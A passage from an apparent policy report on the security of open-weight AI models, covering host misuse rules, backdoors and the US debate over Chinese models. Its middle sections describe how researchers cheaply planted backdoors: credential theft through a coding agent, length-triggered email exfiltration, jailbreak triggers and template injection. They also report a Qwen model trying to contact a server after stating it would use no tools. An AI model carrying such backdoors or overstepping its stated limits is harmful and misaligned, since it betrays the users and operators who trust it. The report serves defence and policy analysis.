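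Some governments have made rules for their own staff instead. Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office tells government departments not to put classified or personal data into outside AI platforms. Taiwan's Executive Yuan bars confidential information from generative AI, except in closed, on-premises systems that officials have confirmed are secure.

Rules against misuse would conflict with the privacy that customers want. Providers of closed models search old records for misuse, but a host that stores nothing can only judge each request as it arrives. The Safety Retention tier is a compromise, but it creates a store of prompts that thieves could steal, as someone did at Together. A router can notice a long attack that uses several hosts more easily than a single host can, because it sees requests to many hosts, but this also makes it a better target for thieves.

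Filters would also block some defenders, just as closed providers' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July. Identity checks hinder defenders less, since a known security team could get wider access, but they don't stop a host from leaking what it receives.

The removal of the three hosts shows that a router can act quickly when its customers benefit. Customers gain less from identity checks, and a rival can offer the same open-weight models without them. If only one router introduced strict checks, it would probably lose business without stopping much misuse. Governments that want such checks will have to require them of all large hosts and routers at once.

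One recent change would make that easier. On 16 November OpenRouter announced that it now powers inference on Hugging Face, so the main site for downloading open-weight models now relies on a router to serve people who want to rent them. OpenRouter was already handling more than three trillion tokens a day in June, and about ten times that by late November. A regulator could reach many users through this one company, but a failure there also affects them all. OpenRouter went down on 17 and 19 February because of a fault at its cache supplier (OpenRouter, 2026).

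### Getting around the hosts

A determined user can rent computers directly and load the weights onto them. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so three servers with eight chips each could hold Kimi K3 with memory to spare. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, they would cost $72 an hour. A 48-hour job, the longest Epoch AI allowed GLM-5.3 for each attempt on Firefox, would cost about $3,500. A criminal group could afford that, though it would also need someone who can set up the model.

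Attackers can run models more cheaply on other people's machines. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the open internet, of which only 2 percent required a login. Few of them are likely to run models as large as K3, but smaller models are enough for many attacks. Attackers can also use stolen keys, as strangers did with the key in the April study, which makes their requests appear under an innocent customer's name.

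Checks at hosts and routers would therefore mainly stop people with little money or skill. A skilled group that rents its own machines still has to pay a cloud company, which could check the group's identity. But a cloud company that rents out bare machines doesn't normally see the prompts, so it could judge the customer only by identity and payment.

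## Backdoors planted in open-weight models

A company can avoid leaks at hosting companies by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but must then trust the file it downloads. The file may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as a phrase or date. In 2026, researchers planted backdoors in popular open-weight models for very little money, and the altered models still did well on ordinary tests. There is much less evidence that anyone has done this to real users.

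### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Testers give a model many tasks and grade its answers. A backdoored model gets normal scores on these tasks, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. If the trigger is a particular pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs. Trying them all at one per second would take 79 years.

Some backdoors switch on when the input reaches a certain length, without any unusual words. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes one, MetaBackdoor, from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo. In one demonstration, once a conversation passed 700 tokens, the model tried to email it to someone else in 75 percent of trials. A filter that scans for suspicious text misses this trigger, but a tester who ran long conversations and read the results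 might notice the behavior.

Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. MetaBackdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

### Credentials stolen through a coding tool

Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, for *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026. They trained it on 625 examples of requests to a coding agent, 125 of which taught it to run the researchers' program when it saw a secret phrase. The final training run took about two and a half hours on a rented graphics card, and the total cost was under $50.

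The altered model ran the program for all 50 test requests that contained the phrase, and behaved normally on all 50 that didn't. The researchers then used the model inside OpenAI's Codex agent. When the phrase appeared, it sent the project's credentials to a server they controlled. The model had learned only a web address for the program, so whoever controls that address could replace the program months later without changing the model.

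A backdoored model that gives normal answers to all 50 test requests may still misfire on others. A model that misfired on 5 percent of ordinary requests would pass that test about 8 percent of the time (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08), and each misfire in real use could reveal the backdoor.

An attacker also has to get the trigger phrase into the model's input. This is easy with a public chatbot, because the attacker can type it. For a private coding agent, the phrase would have to appear in something the agent reads, unless the trigger occurs naturally, as a date does.

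ProjectDiscovery focuses on "abliterated" models, which have been modified not to refuse requests, because the most common reason people download altered weights without checking them is to get one. Users who can't modify a model themselves have to trust a stranger's copy.

### BadEngram

*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor while leaving nearly all of a model unchanged. The attack targets a type of memory found in some recent models, a very large table of learned values. The model looks up entries for short sequences of tokens as it reads, and a "gate" controls how strongly each entry affects the answer.

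The researchers tested the attack on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They changed only the parameters that connect the memory table to the rest of the model, 32.8 million out of 176 billion, or about 0.019 percent. The backdoor made the model stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained a meaningless code. The researchers trained a separate copy for each of two public sets of harmful requests and wrapped every request in a jailbreak prompt.

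| Harmful requests the model carried out | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, HarmBench (115 requests) | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered model, HarmBench | 0.9% | 47.8% |
| Original model, AdvBench (50 requests) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, AdvBench | 0.0% | 64.0% |

A person who read all 165 answers to triggered prompts disagreed with the automated judge on two. On 100 harmless factual questions, the altered model scored 84 percent and the original 87 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

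The team also built a much smaller model to check how the attack works. Its backdoor fired on 96.6 percent of triggered inputs and 0.1 percent of others. When the team restored the original memory values, the success rate on triggered inputs fell to 0.15 percent, so the backdoor worked through the memory. They did not repeat this check on Qwen.

People can remove the refusals from their own copy of an open-weight model, so this backdoor matters most when someone else runs the altered copy as a public service. The attacker can type the code and get answers that the operator believes the model would refuse to give.

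### Strangers who repost a model

In both experiments, the attacker takes a published model, alters it and passes it on. Several other teams have shown that this is easy. A researcher at the security firm AISLE planted the same backdoor in five major open-weight models, with one small fine-tune per model, according to AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. A Microsoft technique called Lazarus needs no training and changes fewer than 10 of a model's neurons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use it.

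An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing the weights. Models come with a template, a small file that formats the conversation before the model reads it, and someone who reposts a model can hide instructions in this file. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* describes tests of this method on eighteen models from seven families.

The clearest real attack used ordinary malware. AI Productivity's *Fake Privacy Filter Model on Hugging Face Confirmed as Credential-Stealing Malware* reports that a Hugging Face package posed as an OpenAI privacy tool and that its script for loading the model stole the user's credentials. Criminals may see little reason to alter weights while ordinary malware still works. Backdoors in weights are also harder to notice than malware, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

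### The original developer

A backdoor in the developer's original release would reach all of the model's users, including careful ones who download only from the official page. The developer could plant it deliberately or publish it without knowing. MetaBackdoor required as few as 90 poisoned training examples, few enough for an outsider to slip into a data set that many people contribute to.

Suspicion has fallen mainly on Chinese models, and the evidence so far consists of odd behaviour that nobody has shown to be deliberate. For *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the US government contractor Booz Allen asked four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 to write an internal administration tool, first for an unnamed customer and then for a US government agency. Naming the agency raised the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder's code by 130 percent and those of two other Chinese models by 20 and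 5 percent. Claude's score fell by 18 percent. The score of the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, did not change and was the lowest of all five, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to the security of its code.

Booz Allen, which wants Chinese models banned from government work, says it saw no backdoors in the code and has no proof that the flaws were intentional. It calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment.

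The AI security company Hirundo found a smaller difference in October. Qwen3-Coder produced vulnerable applications 70 percent of the time for a US defence contractor and 59 percent of the time for a Chinese customer, according to iXBT's *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). The 19 percent figure in Arghire's *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (2026) is the same result expressed as a relative increase (70 / 59 ≈ 1.19). Whether chance could explain the gap depends on the number of applications. With 100 for each customer, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, and with 1,000 each, almost never. The gap disappeared after an adjustment to the model.

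CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. This could be an accidental effect of training the model to avoid those topics rather than a deliberate backdoor, but customers would get vulnerable code in either case.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, accused Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next of trying to contact an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. Cohere's researchers had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote that it would not use any tools, but then surveyed the computer it was on and tried to upload a test file to the server. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports that Cohere's isolated test environment blocked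 the attempt. Such attempts made up fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions, but Cohere points out that there could be up to 100 a week on a service handling 10 million actions a week.

Critics offered a more innocent explanation, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, they argued, and if these stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model could have learned to do the same. Cohere published its logs. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that a sceptic who studied them was convinced that the model invents suspicious web addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor.

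A leftover from training seems more likely to me too, because the attempts were rare and the file contained nothing of value, though a cautious spy might also start with a test. Either way, the file could have reached Beijing from a laptop with normal internet access.

### What a signature proves

Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance on open-weight models in October 2026. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that their advice on tampering is to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning a company should find out where a file came from before testing what it does.

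The main tool for detecting altered model files is a cryptographic signature. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of the files and signs it with a secret key. A user then calculates the fingerprint of the downloaded files and checks that it matches the signed one. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so this check catches an edit to 0.019 percent of the parameters as easily as an edit to all of them. Fogel and colleagues wrote such a checker, which accepted the original Qwen model and rejected their altered one. The signature has to cover every file, because their attack left the memory table unchanged and a check of that table alone would have missed it.

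A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the signer published. It doesn't show that they were safe when published, so it would not reveal a backdoor that the developer planted or let in through poisoned data. It also doesn't show that the signer is trustworthy. The people behind the fake OpenAI tool could have signed their own package, and only a user who checked for OpenAI's signature would have noticed the fake.

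Signatures are also less useful for altered versions, which many people need. Shrinking a model to fit a smaller machine produces new files that no longer match the developer's signature. Users can trust whoever shrank the model or shrink the signed original themselves. For fine-tuned models, Microsoft suggests comparing the weights with the original, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while an implant like Lazarus changes a few by a lot.

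When a model has no signature, Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to record its integrity as an open risk.

### Tests, then limits on what the model can reach

Once a company knows where a model came from, it can test how the model behaves. Microsoft has built a scanner that searches the weights for memorised training text and for phrases that change the model's behaviour in unusual ways, without needing to know the trigger in advance. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, so it might miss a model that writes slightly worse code for some customers.

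A model can also pass a scan and still contain a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes image-recognition models that researchers built with a backdoor that stays inactive until a user adapts the model to a particular task. Two published detection methods failed to flag any of the six poisoned models, and after adaptation the trigger worked close to 99 percent of the time. The result covers only image models, but it is a good reason to test the adapted model as well as the downloaded one.

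Since tests can miss a backdoor, companies should also limit what a model can do. The usual measures are to give an agent only the permissions it needs, run its code in isolation, restrict its internet connections and require a person to approve risky commands. Microsoft and Nvidia also recommend filters on inputs and answers, which a company can update faster than the weights.

| Case | Would the developer's signature expose it? | What would limit the harm? |
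|---|---|---|
| ProjectDiscovery's altered Qwen | Yes, the copy would not match | Blocking internet connections and keeping credentials out of reach |
| BadEngram | Yes, if the signature covers the whole model | Filtering answers |
| Fake OpenAI tool | Yes, it would lack OpenAI's signature | Opening it on an isolated machine |
| Qwen's attempted upload | No, the behaviour is presumably in Alibaba's own release | Blocking internet connections, as Cohere did |
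| Less secure code for some customers | No, for the same reason | Reviewing and testing the code |

These limits apply to closed models too, because a coding agent with access to passwords can leak them whoever made the model.

### Does publishing the weights help people find flaws?

Supporters of open-weight models say that publishing the weights makes AI more trustworthy. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* argues that users need to be able to understand and secure what they run. Programmers can find a malicious line in open-source software by reading the code, but no one can read a model's billions of weights that way. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, the developer sshh12 plotted the difference between a normal model and a backdoored one to show how little a person can learn from comparing them.

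Having the weights still helps in practice. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, and so does the comparison that reveals an edit like Lazarus. Outsiders could also use their own copies to test the accusation against Qwen. But it is easier to learn from the weights what a model does than why it does it. The reasons might be clearer from the training data and environments, which developers seldom publish. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports Cohere's view that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can say whether the behaviour was deliberate.

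Users of a closed model can study its answers to prompts, but they can't scan the weights or compare them with an earlier copy. They have to trust the provider's staff and security, and an intruder or a dishonest employee with access to the stored weights could make the same kind of edit as Lazarus. But users who buy directly from the provider don't have to worry about altered copies from strangers, and the provider can fix a flaw for everyone at once.

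Users of open-weight models can download them from many sources, but no provider repairs their copies. They can avoid much of the risk by downloading a signed model from its developer and keeping that file. Because the file doesn't change, test results from March still apply in June, whereas the provider of a closed model can replace it at any time.

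## The US dispute over restricting Chinese open-weight models

After Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, US officials began to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models, and much of the American technology industry asked them not to. By 5 December the government had ordered civilian agencies to remove the products of one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, from their computers, but private companies could still use any Chinese model. Most of the proposed limits would apply to American businesses and agencies. They could reduce the risks those users take and their dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they would do little to stop criminals, who can download the same weights and ignore the rules.

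### From Kimi K3 to the defence bill

Congress was examining Chinese models before Kimi K3 came out. On 29 April two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China, opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of them (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). They wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, and later to the delivery company DoorDash.

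Kimi K3 went online on 16 July and nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price. Within days, reports emerged that parts of the Trump administration were weighing restrictions. One option was sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend. The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, 2026) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). On 3 August, Microsoft put the total at more than 270.

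Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate statement on 27 July, the day by which Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights.

In the autumn the government moved from considering limits to adopting a few. US security agencies accused six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation in September, and the Department of Homeland Security published an order against DeepSeek in October. On 18 November Reuters reported a plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and the two House committees published their findings two days later.

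### What the letter's signatories argue and concede

The signatories never mention China. They defend open weights in general, as a way for hospitals, factories and small firms to use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They argue that open weights bring competition among chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers, and protect customers from being locked in to one provider. They ask the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers and for shared training data and evaluation tools, and they ask it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

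The officials, however, were considering limits only on Chinese models. A company barred from using Kimi K3 could still have downloaded Llama or gpt-oss. The letter's argument for openness applies to such a limit mainly because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Judging by Raschka's December estimates, a ban on Chinese models would set American users of open weights back by roughly three months, in addition to any effect on their costs.

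On security, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that developers have no control over weights after release, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose a prohibition, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that a handful of closed providers would be single points of failure. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the company was hacked supports the argument about defenders, and the June order against Anthropic supports the one about single points of failure.

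Their preference for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" is hard to reconcile with what they concede. Waiting for proof of harm is reasonable when a regulator can then take the product off the market. But published weights cannot be recalled, so by the time harm is proven, it is too late to act on the model itself.

### Anthropic's position

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and argued that a ban would not address the two dangers that worry him most. The first is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States has. Whether that government's developers publish weights is irrelevant, because the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. The second is the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Banning American businesses from using the models would not help prevent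 this, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been the aim.

Anthropic wants three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

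The two sides disagree less than their statements suggest. Neither wants a ban, both accept that open weights lower costs and give customers more control, and both want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models. They differ over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and treatments take years. For hacking, the evidence so far is mixed. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's investigators, but GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into exploits faster than Mozilla usually ships the fixes. Amodei proposes testing each model before release, because release cannot be undone.

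### More risk "by definition"

In October Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, went further than Amodei had. He told Bloomberg TV at a summit in Dublin that "by definition, there's more risk" with open models (Bergen and Mackenzie, *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*). He also said "I can't talk for open models" and based his concern on Anthropic's work to secure its own models.

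The claim is true in the sense that a developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor or withdraw the model, as the letter's signatories admit. But Amodei had written in July that whether open models pose a greater risk should emerge from testing "rather than be decided in advance", and Princen's version makes the greater risk true by definition. It also leaves out capability. A small open-weight model that can barely write a working script is less dangerous than a frontier model whose filters someone has bypassed.

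The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has responded to such claims without naming Princen. It argues that neither open nor closed models are inherently better, and that the greater danger is government favouring one over the other, which would reduce innovation and liberty in the United States. It concedes that the use of Chinese models in certain infrastructure may deserve discussion. The response is weak on security because it doesn't address the removal of safeguards or the fact that released weights can't be recalled. It also wrongly blames Claude for the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out. Cato cites a January 2026 study that found open models performing at more than 90 percent of closed models' level. This is a good argument that open models are useful, but it also makes the question of misuse more pressing.

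### What each side has to gain

Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so cheap open-weight models increase demand for its products whoever trained them. Microsoft rents out computing power. Together AI, which also signed the letter, sells access to Chinese models, and DoorDash uses them. Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, would lose from limits on open weights in general but could gain customers from limits on Chinese models. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI income from closed models and could also profit from a ban, though signing had little downside for them because the letter doesn't require anything of them.

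Anthropic depends on closed models more than either does. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, and David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused it of using safety to defend its business. Kimi K3 undercuts its Claude models on price. Stricter testing rules would probably burden open-weight rivals more than Anthropic, and less distillation would protect the value of its models. Princen runs sales to start-ups, and the company was preparing to go public. The House committees have no products to sell, but they consulted frontier AI developers about those developers' competitors.

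The most credible statements are therefore those that go against the speaker's interest. For example, the signatories admit that published weights cannot be controlled, and Amodei admits that a ban would protect American laboratories without stopping attackers.

### Banning the models or blacklisting their makers

The government has several ways to limit the use of Chinese models, and they bind different people.

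| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on commercial use | American companies | Discussed, not adopted |
| Entity List | Companies that supply the listed firm | Z.ai is listed; a listing of DeepSeek is on hold |
| Procurement rules | Federal agencies and their contractors | In force against DeepSeek at civilian agencies; wider rules proposed |
| Security warnings | Nobody | Published in September |
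| Disclosure | American companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion |
| Mandatory pre-release testing | Developers and hosts within reach of US law | Proposed; testing is voluntary |

A ban on commercial use would be the most direct restriction. American inference hosts would have to stop serving Chinese models, and large companies would comply because they have lawyers and auditors. But existing copies would remain, and a small firm running GLM-5.2 on its own server would be hard to catch. The committees' first finding is that much of the current use is hard to track.

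A US rule on which models companies such as Airbnb may use for customer service would also not stop attackers from using Chinese ones. In the foreword to their joint report, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), the chairmen describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the intruder used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

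The stronger argument for a ban concerns dependence on Chinese models. Garbarino and Moolenaar compare the models with equipment from Huawei, which the House Intelligence Committee called a threat in 2012. Small carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen write that models are worse in one respect, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without anyone disclosing the origin.

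The comparison is also weaker because an open-weight model keeps working without its maker. A company that rents one through a router can often switch by naming a different model, although the chairmen say that replacing a deeply embedded model can take months. American companies could still lose access to the next version. The report notes that new licences make some large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

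The cost of a ban to a company would depend on which model replaced the Chinese one. The company in the earlier example, which sends three-quarters of its billion monthly tokens to GLM-5.2 and the rest to Claude Fable 5, pays about $4,300 a month at July's list prices. Replacing GLM-5.2 with the closed American model Grok 4.5 would raise the bill to about $4,800, around 12 percent more. Using Fable 5 for everything would nearly triple it. So the price difference would be modest wherever a cheap American model can do the job. Companies that need to run a model themselves would lose more, and a complete ban would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in.

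American suppliers need a licence, which is hard to get, to sell to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms in 2025, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the administration had listed no Chinese developer over distillation.

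The list restricts what American companies can sell to a developer, but not their use of what the developer gives away. Z.ai, which the committees call by its other name, Zhipu, is already on the list, and American hosts still serve its GLM models. A listing might slow a developer's next model by cutting off supplies, but it does not restrict weights that are already public. Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding business with the developer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were possible for companies found guilty of theft through distillation, but the administration had not imposed any by mid-November.

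### Keeping Chinese models out of government

On 24 July, the day of the industry letter, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order excluding DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. The order became public on 19 October. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but the other reports agree on July.) Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that they must also remove other companies' tools built on DeepSeek, and that national security systems fall under separate authorities.

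Contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clauses must also make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used DeepSeek, and report anything they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The order took effect when Mullin signed it, almost three months before contractors could read the notice. Agencies have 60 days from issue to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice was published. Agencies presumably received the order directly, but a contractor that wanted its customer to request an exception would have learned of the order too late.

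Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's online service, which keeps data on servers in China, collects personal information and could pass prompts to the Chinese government. None of that happens when an agency runs the weights on its own computers. Mullin also said the models themselves may contain malware or vulnerabilities, but the research cited for this found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order therefore covers more than the evidence supports. Still, a government may choose its suppliers cautiously, and procurement rules are easier to enforce than a general ban because agencies control their own machines and contractors sign agreements.

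The order's bigger weakness is that it names only one developer. An agency could replace DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen, and Reuters found in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

Several proposals would close that gap. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would ban all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on restricted models. The House report goes beyond the government's own systems and recommends prohibiting Chinese models in federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them, according to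 Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

The most detailed text is Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill. Zhou describes it as restricting models from ten Chinese developers at the Department of Defense, along with "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression. Officials may be able to identify a fine-tuned copy by comparing its weights with the original's, because the two are similar. A distilled model has its own weights, so only the developer's training records would show which model it was distilled from. This makes another of the House recommendations important, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models and other components in a product. Its accuracy would depend on each supplier knowing and disclosing what its own suppliers used.

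Rules for government purchases can also affect the private market. Zhou expects companies that serve federal agencies or defence contractors to cut back on Chinese models in all their work, because running two sets of systems is inconvenient.

None of these wider rules was law in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. They had not released the final text, so it was not known whether the bill would include Section 1651. The separate bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Garbarino and Moolenaar will also lose their committee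 chairmanships.

### Warnings and disclosure

In their September advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). It was not binding, and it chiefly concerned harm to American developers, so it gave companies choosing a model little new information about their own risk. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter were still Chinese, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, though more cautious companies may have reacted differently.

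In response to attention from Congress, Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor now also has a commercial reason to switch, because SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of the company in August.

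The disclosure plan would rely on the same kind of pressure. Three people cited by Reuters said the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites (CNA, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Officials hoped to discourage use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

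Disclosure would not remove any copies of the models, and criminals would not comply, but it could reveal some of the private use that does not show up in router data. A rule that covered only direct use would miss a lot, since a firm whose programmers used Composer 2 might not have known that it was built on a Chinese model. A notice that only named the model could also mislead. Airbnb, which the plan would cover, told Reuters that it uses its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, but customers who read that Airbnb uses Qwen might think their messages go to China. A more useful notice would name the model, who runs it and where the data goes. It would also apply to American models, because the leaks that Dragos found depended more on who hosted the model than on its country of origin.

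In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, published by Lawfare, Uren (2026) says the House report is vague about the security risk to users. The committees say ordinary evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren replies that this is presumably true of any AI system. The companies under investigation seemed to be taking sensible precautions. DoorDash, for example, said it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks model files against cryptographic fingerprints.

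Uren prefers the committees' proposal to build an American alternative. Mint describes it as a national initiative that would combine public computing power, shared evaluation and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Such a programme would need no enforcement, because companies would choose the American model if it were good and cheap enough. There are early signs of an American alternative even without the programme. Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October, and Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company. But a good American model would mostly address dependence on Chinese models, since attackers could also download it if it were as capable as Kimi K3.

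### Testing a model whose developer refuses

Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing is the only one of the three measures that directly addresses misuse of published weights. Developers would have to submit capable models for testing of cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

American law does not require this, since the June executive order is voluntary. Bills in Congress differ over what should happen when a model is dangerous. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would bar covered developers from deploying models, including by open-source release, unless they take part in federal testing. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan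 published in June relied on audits by private firms and gave no agency the power to block a model before release.

Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds an emergency power. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* says the commerce secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. It applies to "large frontier developers", and Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) refers to thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. A foreign laboratory that trains cheaply and earns little might fall below those thresholds. Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and may go ahead without Obernolte.

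If a law like the 2025 bill had been in force in July and Moonshot had declined to submit Kimi K3 for testing, the government could have fined Moonshot $1 million a day, but would have struggled to collect from a company in Beijing. It could also have forbidden American hosts to serve K3 and ordered Hugging Face not to list it. Most American businesses would then have lost access, and Moonshot would have lost revenue from them. The weights would still have been available from a Chinese site or a file-sharing network, and a hacker anywhere could have used them. When a developer refuses to comply, mandatory testing therefore becomes a ban on business use, with the same weakness that Amodei sees in such bans.

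Amodei recognises part of this difficulty, writing that effective testing "would need to be global" and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He argues that agreement may be possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Cooperation on hacking looks harder, since governments use hacking tools themselves.

Some Chinese developers might agree to tests to keep their American customers. Moonshot and Z.ai, for example, sell access to their models as well as giving away the weights. A law could make them choose between testing and exclusion from the US market. This would work less well on a developer whose state backers care more about spreading the model than about American revenue. Z.ai's own safety evaluations did not keep it from publishing GLM-5.3, so tests would help only if someone also decided which results should prevent publication.

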